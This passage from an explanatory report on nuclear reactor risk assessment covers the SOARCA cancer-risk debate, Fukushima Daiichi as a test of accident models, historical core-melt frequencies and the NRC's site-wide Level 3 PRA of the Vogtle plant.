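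The voting record, NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analysis* (2008), shows that all four commissioners approved the recommendation. Jaczko also wanted estimates of contaminated land and its cost, but the staff were told in a second memorandum not to delay the study to add economic consequences.

The final report estimated cancer risk only within 50 miles and used three dose models: the linear model, the Health Physics Society's thresholds, and a threshold of 0.62 rem a year, about what an average American gets from natural and medical sources. The 0.62 rem threshold cut the estimated risk by a factor of about 100 for the smaller releases and 3 for the larger ones. Much of that reduction follows from the assumption that people would return home under Pennsylvania's half-rem limit, which keeps most later doses below the threshold.

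### One total, two populations

Jaczko illustrated the problem with totals by comparing two groups that receive the same combined dose of 100,000 person-rem. The table adds a conventional rate of one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem and assumes that everyone receives the dose within a year.

| | 100,000 people, 1 rem each | 10 million people, 0.01 rem each |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's added chance of dying of cancer | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
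| Expected deaths, no threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths, counting only doses above 0.62 rem a year | 50 | 0 |
| Expected deaths, counting only doses above 5 rem a year | 0 | 0 |

The total of 50 doesn't show that people in the first group face 100 times the risk, but individual risk alone leaves out the size of the population. SOARCA's best estimate for the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom was an average risk of 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> within 50 miles, or about 1 in 33,000. Roughly 5 million people live that close, so the expected number of deaths is about 150. The later uncertainty analysis found an average risk of 1 in 10,000, which gives about 500 deaths. Both figures are well above the preliminary total of 25, which may have left out low doses.

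One argument against publishing totals is that nobody could identify those deaths, since about 10,000 people in a population of that size die of cancer every year. Another is that the totals depend heavily on the least certain part of the dose model. Lyons went further and quoted a former ICRP chairman's view that if the risk to the most exposed person is trivial, the total risk is trivial, however many people are exposed.

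Cochran and McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued for publishing the combined dose. In *Estimating Latent Cancer Risk in SOARCA* (2008), they pointed out that society needs it to decide whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. The NRC itself uses the combined dose to value improvements.

They had two other good objections. First, an average over a circle mixes people downwind with people the plume misses, and adults with children, who are more vulnerable to radioactive iodine. Second, a threshold of 0.01 rem makes little biological sense, because everyone already receives 20 to 30 times that much from other sources. It can still serve as a policy convention for ignoring risks too small to matter, but it isn't a finding about cancer.

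Cochran and McKinzie proposed a graph showing how many people would face more than each level of risk. Readers who believed in a threshold could choose their own cutoff. This would have been better than the NRC's choice because it would have shown both the size of the risk and the number of people who bear it. The staff had reason to fear selective quotation, but withholding the total does not prevent it. They acknowledged that others would do the calculation with the linear model if the NRC did not.

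### The 2026 radiation protection proposal

A rule the NRC proposed on July 15, 2026 also concerns low doses. Nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material currently have to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. The NRC wants to replace this requirement with a graded system in which precautions become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. The general limit for the public would stay at 0.1 rem a year, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

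Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Lyman warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. In the letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Kaptur and Murray note that plants could average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, request higher dose limits for the public. They ask the NRC for the scientific basis of the changes.

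Dropping ALARA would not in itself change estimates like SOARCA's, because the rule governs doses from normal work and operation, not from accidents. Ending the duty to reduce small doses also does not imply that they are harmless. The estimates would fall if the NRC adopted a dose threshold as its main cancer model, and rise if the authorities let people return to land with higher contamination.

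## Fukushima Daiichi as a test of the models

SOARCA was nearly through peer review on March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors running at the time, Units 1, 2 and 3, were boiling-water reactors with Mark I containments, like those at Peach Bottom. They shut down safely, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 meters high flooded the site and left five of its six reactors in station blackout. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and explosions wrecked the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

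The accident tests the US studies on their physics, where they did best, and on their accident frequencies and their choice of what to include.

### The blackout SOARCA had modeled

SOARCA had analyzed the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Unit 1 lost its batteries as well as its generators and soon had no cooling, as in SOARCA's short-term blackout. At Units 2 and 3, steam-driven pumps kept the cores cool for a time, as in the long-term blackout.

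The table compares SOARCA's times for Peach Bottom with those in a later reconstruction of the Fukushima accident, *Sandia National Laboratories' Contribution to the OECD/NEA BSAF Phase II Project*, by Andrews, Faucett and colleagues. Most of the Fukushima times are also model results, fitted to pressure readings, because nobody could observe the cores melting.

| Hours after the earthquake | Peach Bottom, short-term | Unit 1 | Peach Bottom, long-term | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
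|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling stops | 0 | 1 | 5 | about 70 | about 35 |
| Fuel damage begins | 1 | 3.5 | 9 to 10 | 76 | 43 |
| Molten fuel leaves the vessel | 8.5 | 10.5 | 20 | 97 | 58 |

After cooling stopped, Unit 1's vessel held for about nine and a half hours, compared with eight and a half in SOARCA. Units 2 and 3 are harder to compare because fire engines later pumped in an unknown amount of water. *MELCOR Applications to SOARCA and Fukushima* (Gauntt, 2014) called the real accidents "slight variants" of those in SOARCA. This description fits the order of events but overstates the similarity when it comes to the pumps and the hydrogen.

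In SOARCA's simulated long-term blackout, the steam-driven pump stops about an hour after the batteries run out, because it overfills the reactor and floods its own steam line. At Fukushima Daiichi, Unit 2's pump ran uncontrolled for nearly three days on a mixture of steam and water. At Unit 3, where some battery power survived, one pump ran for 21 hours and then a second took over.

SOARCA was therefore too pessimistic about how long the pumps would run. Chang and colleagues explain that during the extra time, the pumps' exhaust steam heated the large pool in the containment, so the pressure was already high when the fuel began to melt. Hydrogen raised the pressure further and probably forced open the seals around the containment's lid. The hydrogen then collected at the top of the reactor building, whereas in SOARCA most of it escaped near the bottom, through the hole in the containment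 wall. The real explosions were much larger than the fires in the model. Hydrogen from Unit 3 probably also flowed through shared ventilation pipes into Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel.

SOARCA was too optimistic about outside help. It ended its simulated Peach Bottom releases at 48 hours, assuming that crews would have flooded the reactor building by then. At Fukushima nobody managed to flood the buildings, and substantial releases occurred after 48 hours.

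The size of the release supports SOARCA. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated that 2 to 8 percent of the three cores' iodine-131 and 1 to 3 percent of their cesium-137 reached the air. SOARCA's simulated blackouts at Peach Bottom released 1 to 12 percent of the iodine and at most about 2 percent of the cesium. All these figures are far below those in SST1, the worst release in the 1982 siting study.

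The benefit of a smaller release shrinks with distance from the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* reports that within 50 miles of Peach Bottom, SOARCA's average cancer risk was still about a third of the risk with the 1982 release. Within ten miles the gap was a factor of 16, so the group went too far in concluding that SOARCA had essentially confirmed the older studies. But the risk at greater distances matters, since fallout at Fukushima forced people to leave towns some 25 miles away. Most of Fukushima's release blew out over the Pacific, so the accident is only a weak test of how many people such a release would harm.

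### Fitting the models to the accident

The NRC and the Department of Energy then paid for a reconstruction with MELCOR, the code SOARCA had used. Gauntt, Kalinich and colleagues (2012), in *Fukushima Daiichi Accident Study*, reported that the results followed the general trends in the measured pressures and increased confidence in the code. But the analysts had adjusted the models to get this agreement:

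- For Unit 1, they slightly raised the pressure at which the containment lid began to leak.
- For Unit 2, the model at first gave containment pressures far above the measured ones, so they assumed a hole in the containment. They also set the pump's flow to reproduce the water-level readings.
- For Unit 3, different assumptions about the pumps, the timing and the water from fire engines gave anything from no melted fuel to the collapse of nearly the whole core.

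In the 2012 reconstruction, Unit 2's core stayed largely intact, though the analysts warned that they had probably underestimated the damage. An international comparison of accident codes, summarized in NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, later supported this warning, concluding that Unit 2's vessel had failed and released a fairly small amount of debris.

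Sandia's contribution to that comparison involved even more fitting. The analysts chose the times at which Unit 1's steam line broke, its core collapsed and its vessel failed. They set Unit 2's main containment failure at 92 hours because the wind was then blowing northwest, toward the most contaminated land. The model's match with the contamination map therefore cannot confirm the timing of the release. Andrews and colleagues call this a "forensic approach" and acknowledge that a calculation made in advance would not have agreed so closely with the data.

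The teams in the comparison came from eight countries at first and eleven later. They all found that Unit 1's core had melted completely, but their estimates of when its vessel failed ranged from 7.5 to 17 hours after shutdown. They disagreed at first about whether the vessels of Units 2 and 3 had failed.

Nearly all the codes calculated that molten fuel would keep eroding the concrete under Unit 1 for as long as the simulation ran, about three weeks. Inspections in 2022 and 2023 found damage, including places where the concrete had crumbled away and left the steel reinforcement standing, but no sign of unlimited erosion. *Analysis of the Long-Term Interaction Between Molten Core and Dry Concrete* (Pellegrini, Journeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this discrepancy a "prediction error".

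Several of the teams then repeated the calculation for a simplified pit, all starting from the same conditions. Their results were closer together, but the codes still predicted unlimited erosion. The shared inputs may partly explain that prediction, because in all of them less heat escaped from the top of the debris than the fuel produced. The codes' agreement was therefore poor evidence that they were right.

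### How often cores have melted

The accident also prompted researchers to compare calculated frequencies with the worldwide record. The comparison is difficult because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events, counting Fukushima as one event, in more than 19,000 reactor-years through 2021. The table shows how the rate depends on what is counted. The intervals assume that accidents occur independently at a constant rate, and the US total is approximate.

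| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten events | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 19,000 | 3,800 | 1,600 to 12,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 3 | 19,000 | 6,300 | 2,200 to 31,000 |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 19,000 | 9,500 | 2,600 to 78,000 |
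| US reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 800 to 180,000 |

Core damage frequencies are rates per reactor, so Fukushima should count as three events when calculating an average. But the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence, and the interval in the second row is too narrow.

US studies have typically put the core damage frequency between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year. If the world average had been 10<sup>-4</sup>, the expected number of accidents in 19,000 reactor-years would have been about two, and the chance of three or more about 30 percent. At 10<sup>-5</sup>, the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 1,000. The record practically rules out 10<sup>-5</sup> as an average for all the reactors that have ever run. It is compatible with 10<sup>-4</sup> if one counts only the three famous accidents,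 but not all ten.

Longer lists usually include accidents at sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors, such as the partial melt at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966. The NRC's studies did not cover those designs or claim to describe Soviet or Japanese plants. US reactors have run for roughly 4,100 reactor-years since 1979 without a core melt. The chance of such a record is 66 percent if the melt rate is 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year and 96 percent if it is 10<sup>-5</sup>, so the record hardly helps to choose between those rates. It does suggest that US plants have become safer, since even the lower of the precursor study's estimates for the 1970s would imply about seven accidents over that many reactor-years.

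Several published analyses give higher risks than the official studies. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur within a decade. At that rate, 440 reactors would average 1.2 melts in ten years, with a 30 percent chance of none, so a decade without a melt would be weak evidence against the estimate. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the historical frequency of accidents rated level 7, the top of the international scale, at 14 percent in any five years, with the caveat that the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

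Researchers also disagree about whether the industry has learned from its accidents. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. A study of more than 200 accidents, described by the University of Sussex, found that accidents had become much less frequent, but concluded that disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima were more likely than not to happen once or twice a century. Core melts are too rare to show a trend reliably. Lists of smaller accidents contain more events, but results based on them depend on how consistently people recorded the accidents.

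*Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis 2014), a talk by an NRC commissioner, distinguished such statistics from PRA. Pooling the world's reactors assumes that a plant in Pennsylvania is as dangerous as one in Soviet Ukraine or on a tsunami-prone coast, and it ignores improvements since the 1960s. These are good reasons not to apply the world average to a particular plant.

However, an estimate for a particular plant can be much less accurate. According to slides by Sornette, a professor who studies risk, the calculated frequency for Fukushima was only 10<sup>-7</sup> because the analysts left out external events. If so, the crude world average would have been a far better guide to the danger there.

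### What the studies had left out

The tsunami was about 8 meters higher than the site's defenses were designed for. Most of what followed was outside SOARCA's scope, though earlier US studies had covered some of it.

| At Fukushima | Treatment in earlier US studies |
|---|---|
| Meltdowns at several reactors | NUREG-1150 and SOARCA left them out; an early industry study of Seabrook in New Hampshire considered two reactors |
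| Flooding | The owners' studies of Zion and Indian Point covered floods; SOARCA did not model one |
| Danger to spent fuel pools | WASH-1400 compared the pool with the core and then concentrated on the core; the NRC studied pools at closed plants in 2001; SOARCA left them out |
| Damaged roads and delayed help | SOARCA tested the effect on evacuation but assumed that outside equipment would be working within 48 hours |
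| Deaths caused by evacuation | The main studies did not count them |
| Contaminated land | WASH-1400 and the 1982 siting study estimated the cost; SOARCA did not |

*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes the Seabrook study as an early exception. The plant's second reactor was never finished.

A study that modeled one reactor at a time could not have shown how the accidents at Fukushima made each other worse. Workers spent hours connecting a power truck to a pump at Unit 2. Minutes after they finished, Unit 1 exploded, and the debris damaged the truck and its cables. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) says that a full-scope PRA of a site with several reactors should include the risk of accidents at more than one.

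The spent fuel pools were less dangerous than people feared. Unit 4's pool held the reactor's entire core, and the fuel stayed covered with water. Five days after the earthquake, however, Jaczko, by then the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the pool had no water left. Oak Ridge calculated that without added water, the level would take 11 days to fall to the top of the fuel racks. Sandia's model gave 25 days because it included the building above the pool, which trapped water vapor and slowed evaporation. Without the building in Sandia's model, the two results agreed. Crews added roughly as much water as evaporated, so the pool had probably not leaked.

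SOARCA's prediction of essentially no early deaths from radiation proved right, but the evacuation killed people. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and about 50 hospital and nursing home patients died during or soon after the move. That is about 1 in 3,000 evacuees, several times the 1 in 11,000 cancer risk that SOARCA calculated for people near Peach Bottom after a long-term blackout. Fukushima prefecture later attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, though the earthquake and tsunami had displaced some of these people.

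Evacuation can therefore do more harm than the radiation exposure it prevents, especially to frail people. SOARCA did consider one tradeoff: for its largest release at Peach Bottom, evacuating everyone within 20 miles instead of 10 would cut the average cancer risk within 20 miles by about two-thirds, but would roughly triple the risk within 10 miles because the extra traffic would slow the people closest to the plant. Neither figure includes deaths from the evacuation.

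In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage for Fukushima would cost 13.5 trillion yen, or roughly $25 billion in mid-1970s dollars. WASH-1400 had estimated $14 billion in property damage for an accident with a frequency of once in a billion reactor-years. Fukushima involved three reactors and the two estimates cover somewhat different losses, but the comparison suggests that WASH-1400 greatly underestimated how often such losses would occur.

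### Portable pumps and rejected proposals

An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that long blackouts and accidents at several reactors could strain emergency response. In March 2012 the agency issued three orders. The first required every plant to be able to keep all its reactors and spent fuel pools cool after an extreme external event, even without alternating current. The second required reliable vents at plants with containments like Peach Bottom's or the similar Mark II type. The third required all plants to have better water-level gauges in their spent fuel pools.

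The industry met the first order with a three-stage strategy called FLEX. Crews begin with installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. Finally, more equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

FLEX fixed two weaknesses of the equipment that plants had bought after the September 11 attacks. Plants now had to have enough equipment for every reactor on the site, plus a spare set, and to protect it from floods and earthquakes. FLEX still depends on people connecting hoses and cables under terrible conditions.

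The Commission rejected several stronger measures. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for the vents, while conceding that the calculated benefits alone did not justify the cost. The Commission instead required vents that would work after a core melt, and in 2015 it dropped a planned rule on filters. In 2014 it decided not to make owners move spent fuel out of crowded pools sooner. In 2019 it made the FLEX requirements permanent, but voted 3–2 against requiring owners to protect the equipment from the larger floods and earthquakes that newer studies had identified.

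The NRC used SOARCA's models to analyze filtered vents and spent fuel transfer, but the benefits it calculated also depended on accident frequencies. Fukushima had given some support to the models' estimates of releases, but much less to the low estimates of accident frequency.

In September 2011 the Commission also ordered an assessment of a whole site, with all its reactors and spent fuel, and gave the staff four years to complete it. The draft summary report came out in May 2026.

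## The site-wide Level 3 study of the Vogtle plant

The NRC's staff first proposed a site-wide study in February 2010, a year before Fukushima, because the agency still relied on NUREG-1150 for much of its use of risk estimates. The NRC's *Options for Proceeding with Future Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Activities*, the staff paper behind the 2011 order, lists what had changed since 1990. Plants had new equipment and procedures, and analysts had better models of melting cores. Newer earthquake data had also raised the estimated core damage frequency at about a quarter of operating plants enough to need a closer look. The staff also noted that most PRAs ignored accidents that damage two cores at once, because the NRC applied its safety goals to each reactor separately.

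The staff offered three options: continue ordinary research, spend two years improving the methods first, or start a full study of one site. At a public meeting in April 2011, participants generally favored a full study but worried about its scope, cost and schedule. In September the Commission chose a modified version of the third option.

The project's reports refer only to a "reference plant", but NRC's *Full-Scope Site Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2013) identifies it as Vogtle Units 1 and 2 in Georgia. The operator, Southern Nuclear, volunteered the site with support from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Both units are Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors with large containments.

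The team had a preliminary model of core damage from internal faults by May 2013, but the NRC published no results until April 2022. It then expected to keep releasing volumes through early 2024. By the next batch, that date had slipped to mid-2024, according to the American Nuclear Society news item *NRC seeks public comment on PRA project*. The volumes on shutdown and on the site as a whole came out in August and September 2025, and the draft summary followed in May 2026, after 21 other draft reports. One aim of the project was to learn how much time and money a new Level 3 study realistically requires. This one took more than three times the four years that the Commission had allowed.

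The delay also left the results out of date. The team modeled the plant as it was in 2012, before its owner adopted the portable FLEX equipment. The study does not cover the two additional reactors that started up at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024.

### What "full scope" includes

NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), the official notice of the draft summary, says that the study addresses all hazards, all operating modes, both reactors, the spent fuel pools and the dry casks that hold older fuel. The coverage is thinner in some places than this suggests:

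- For a running reactor, "all hazards" means internal faults, floods inside the plant, fires, earthquakes and high winds. Floods from outside are not on the list, presumably because Vogtle is well inland.
- For a reactor at low power or shut down, the team analyzed only internal faults. It lacked the resources to do more, and methods for the other hazards were less developed.
- The team calculated how often both cores would be damaged for every relevant hazard, but only while both reactors were running. It estimated the resulting deaths and costs for just two kinds of initiating event.
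- It analyzed accidents involving both reactors and the fuel pools for a single class of earthquake.

Even so, the study covers much more than NUREG-1150 did.

### The risk from one reactor

Cooper, Wagner and colleagues published the most recent figures in a July 2026 conference paper. The first two rows cover only the time when the reactor is running, about 93 percent of the year.

| Source of the risk | Releases per year | Risk of cancer death within 10 miles, per year | Combined dose within 50 miles, person-rem per year | Cost within 50 miles, 2015 dollars per year |
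|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running reactor, internal faults and floods | 6.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 9.9 | 80,000 |
| One running reactor, all hazards | 1.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 27 | 230,000 |
| One reactor at low power or shut down, internal faults | 4.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 9.7 | 150,000 |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 0.52 | 8,400 |

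Fires, earthquakes and winds account for more than half of the risk from a running reactor. The cancer risk from all hazards, about 1 in 16 million a year, is 31 times lower than the NRC's health objective. That margin is comfortable but much smaller than the factor of about 7,000 in SOARCA for a long-term blackout, a single accident at a different plant. The highest cancer risk in SOARCA for any one accident at Surry, another pressurized-water reactor, was 1 in 1 billion a year. Differences between the plants explain part of the gap, but the result still supports the advisory committee's complaint that a few accidents cannot represent the risk of a whole plant.

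The July 2026 papers give no estimate of early deaths. In 2022 the NRC said the effects of accidents caused by internal faults and floods at full power were well below its health and safety goals.

Unlike SOARCA, the study reports the combined dose and the cost, so readers can work out the totals. At one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem, 27 person-rem a year averages one death in about 74 years of operation. The figures also show how little a safety improvement can be worth in the NRC's cost-benefit tests. In 2011 the agency valued each person-rem at $2,000. Removing all of the risk from one running reactor for 30 years would avert doses worth $1.6 million and offsite losses of $6.9 million, before discounting.

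A reactor is shut down for only about 7 percent of the year, yet internal faults during shutdown cause about as much expected dose as they do during all the time it runs. Per hour, a release is roughly ten times as likely during shutdown, when crews take equipment apart for maintenance and may open the containment. The shutdown release frequency is also unsettled. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, put it at 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, a quarter of the newer figure, and the 2026 paper does not explain the change.

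Dividing the yearly figures by the release frequencies gives an average dose of about 900,000 person-rem for a release from the fuel pools and 170,000 for one from a running reactor. The pool release would also cost about ten times as much. The pools still add little to the total risk, because the study estimates that such a release would occur only once in 1.7 million years.

### Core damage above the benchmark

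The study estimates the core damage frequency of one running reactor at 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, or once in 8,000 years. This is above the benchmark of 10<sup>-4</sup> that the Commission endorsed in 1990. It is also lower than the release frequency in the table, which is impossible because a reactor cannot have a large release without core damage. Approximations in the later stage of the calculation are the likely cause. Cooper and colleagues discuss "frequency inflation" in their two-reactor release estimates, and the same problem may affect the figures for one reactor.

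The benchmark is not a legal limit, and Vogtle is not necessarily more dangerous than the plants studied earlier, because most of the older figures that meet the benchmark cover only internal faults. NUREG-1150's average for Surry, for example, was 4.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> for internal faults. Adding its averages for fires and earthquakes gives 7.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> with one set of earthquake curves and 1.7 × 10<sup>-4</sup> with the other, and Vogtle's total lies between the two. The Vogtle figure most comparable to those in NUREG-1150's main table is its release frequency of 6.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> for internal faults and floods, which is close to Sequoyah's core damage frequency of 5.7 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

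The 2012 cut-off also raises the total. The team therefore ran a second version, the "FLEX sensitivity case", which includes the portable equipment and new reactor coolant pump seals that Vogtle has since added. Leaking seals had dominated Sandia's 1984 estimate for Zion. In the FLEX case, the release frequency of a running reactor falls from 1.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to 1.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, written for NEI, Anderson (2026) says that FLEX roughly halved the core damage frequency. But the NRC's calculation also included the new seals, so not all of the improvement comes from FLEX.

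Halving 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> gives about 6 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, which is below the benchmark. But according to the 2011 staff paper, the NRC meant its limits for studies that include every contributor to risk, including shutdown. Adding the shutdown release frequency, as a substitute for the shutdown core damage frequency, brings the total back to about 10<sup>-4</sup> per calendar year. FLEX might also lower the shutdown figure, so the updated plant could be above or below the benchmark.

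### How often both cores would be damaged

If Vogtle's two reactors had nothing in common, the chance of damage to both cores in the same year would be 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> squared, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. The study's estimate is 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, some 800 times higher. Cooper and Kuritzky explain how the team reached it:

1. The analysts listed the events that would shut down both reactors, at once or eventually. These were losses of grid power, loss of service water (which cools essential equipment), certain fires, earthquakes and high winds.
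2. They looked for things the reactors share and found few: the switchyards, an alternate power source, some emergency water supplies and several connected buildings.
3. They looked for identical equipment that might fail in both units for the same reason. Most of it was already in the common-cause groups of the single-reactor model. The one new group was the steam-driven feedwater pumps, one in each unit.
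4. For each event, they took the combinations of failures that made up 95 percent of the core damage frequency at one reactor. They gave each combination a coupling factor, which is roughly the chance that the second reactor suffers the same failure once the first has.

The team used generic coupling factors, assigning 0.2 to most common-cause failures. It assigned 1.0, which means the second reactor always fails too, to failures in very large groups of identical parts (such as some in the service water system), certain operator actions (such as restoring grid power), and many failures caused by earthquakes. The team deliberately chose high values because plants have recorded too few failures in such large groups to support better estimates.

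For each combination of failures, the frequency of damage to both cores is:

M = F × S × (C + P − C × P)

F is the frequency with which the combination damages one core. S is the share of initiating events that affect both reactors. C is the coupling factor, and P is the chance that the event would damage the second core anyway. The last term avoids counting the same accident twice.

For example, the study estimates that earthquakes with a ground acceleration of 0.7 to 0.9 times gravity occur about once every 75,000 years. It estimates that they damage both cores 1.85 × 10<sup>-6</sup> times a year, 75 percent as often as they damage a given core. F is therefore about 2.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> for all combinations together, and dividing that by the frequency of the earthquakes gives a P of 0.18. S is 1 because an earthquake shakes both units.

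| Coupling factor, if it were the same for every combination | C + P − C × P | Both cores damaged, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | 0.18 | 4.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 8.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 1 (both always fail) | 1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| The study's mixture | 0.75 | 1.85 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |

The mixture corresponds to an average coupling factor of about 0.7. Assuming no link would cut the result to a quarter, but that would be unrealistic for matching equipment in the same earthquake. The team acknowledged that its earthquake factors were somewhat high and judged from preliminary calculations that the effect was small. The effect must be small in the strongest earthquakes, because each core would probably be damaged whatever happened to the other.

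The full results show how sharply the danger rises with the strength of the shaking:

| Event affecting both reactors | Events per year | Both cores damaged, per year | Chance that both are damaged if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 1.1 × 10<sup>-2</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1 in 6,300 |
| High winds | 8.9 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1 in 11,000 |
| Fires | 5.2 × 10<sup>-2</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1 in 170,000 |
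| Loss of service water | 3.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 9 percent |
| Earthquake, 0.1 to 0.7 g | 1.9 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 1 in 1,900 |
| Earthquake, 0.7 to 0.9 g | 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 14 percent |
| Earthquake, 0.9 to 1.1 g | 4.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 47 percent |
| Earthquake, over 1.1 g | 2.2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 90 percent |

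Earthquakes cause 53 percent of the two-reactor total and loss of service water causes 25 percent. Earthquakes above 0.7 g account for 45 percent, although the study estimates that one occurs about every 50,000 years. No site has records that long, so this part of the estimate depends on the same kind of expert-drawn hazard curves that produced such different results in NUREG-1150.

The service water result has a different weakness. It depends mostly on common-cause failures across the two units, and for some of the parts involved, the analysts assumed that both units would fail together. Using a coupling factor of 0.2 for those parts could lower the estimate severalfold.

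### The site as a whole

Cooper and colleagues calculate how often at least one core would be damaged by adding the frequencies for the two reactors and subtracting the frequency of accidents that damage both, so that those accidents count once. The study's figures give 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> + 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> − 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 2.37 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, or about once in 4,200 years.

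The team did not calculate a total risk for the site. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues give two reasons: a total would offer no new insights, and the project had not analyzed some of the accidents it would have to include, such as one involving a single reactor and both fuel pools. The first reason is weaker, because people who live near the plant bear the risk from everything on the site.

Converted to calendar years, the published cancer risks from two reactors, running and shut down, and from the spent fuel pools add up to roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> a year for someone within ten miles. The overlap should stay in when adding up harm, because two releases do more damage than one. The total is about one-thirteenth of the health objective, which the NRC applies to each reactor separately. It leaves out fires and earthquakes during shutdown, as well as the two newer reactors.

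To study reactors and pools together, the team looked for an earthquake that would force crews to save both at once. It chose the class from 1.1 to 1.5 g because the pools would not need water for days after a weaker earthquake, while a stronger one would slosh out so much water that radiation would keep workers away.

In the chosen scenario, the earthquake causes a station blackout at both reactors and cracks the pools' liners. Crews have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water into the containments. Both jobs need the same portable pump, water tanks and operators. Evacuation ends 12½ hours after the earthquake. If the crews fail, the reactors begin to release radioactive material after 18 to 55 hours, depending on how the containments fail, and the pools after 60 hours or more.

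The estimated frequency of releases from both reactors and the pools is 3.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> a year, or once in 32 million years. If such releases happened, someone living within ten miles would have about a 1 in 560 chance of dying of cancer as a result. That is nearly six times the highest conditional risk in SOARCA's main results. The team got the 1 in 560 figure by adding the harm from the pools to the harm from the reactors, instead of simulating all the releases together. It described the exercise as a proof of concept.

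### Comments and cautions

Anderson sent NEI's comments on July 17, 2026. NEI says the study supports SOARCA's conclusions and shows that the operating fleet has "very large margins" to the safety goals. It wants the final report to state that the project gives no basis for requiring full-scope Level 3 studies of existing plants. NEI also sees no case for widespread multi-reactor or shutdown studies, and wants the NRC to identify a clear regulatory purpose before spending much more on such work. It thinks a Level 3 study could be useful for some advanced reactors but should remain optional.

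Vogtle does have a margin for cancer risk, but a study of one site cannot show that the whole fleet has one. The letter does not mention that the core damage frequency in the main results exceeds the NRC's benchmark. Its claim about SOARCA is also too broad. The average cancer risk per release at Vogtle is 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> (6.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> divided by 1.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup>), slightly higher than that of the worst accident in SOARCA's main results.

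Few others seem to have commented on the project, far fewer than on the draft of WASH-1400. The NRC's *L3PRA Project Volume 5 FRN and Public Comments and Responses* (2026) lists two comments on the shutdown volume, one from Mark Shaver and one from NEI, along with the agency's responses of June 2026. According to the NRC, Thomas McKenna, Anderson and the owners' group for pressurized-water reactors commented on the first results in 2022. The owners' group also took part in the peer review, as did the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and an internal advisory group.

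Cooper and colleagues write that the team simplified or did not fully address some parts of the study because it lacked time, resources and plant information. The study's use of a method does not mean that the NRC endorses it for regulation. The team also changed some of the information that Southern Nuclear supplied to fit the agency's modeling conventions, so the results may differ from the owner's. For these reasons, and because the plant has changed since 2012, the NRC says it will not use the reports as the sole basis for any decision about Vogtle.

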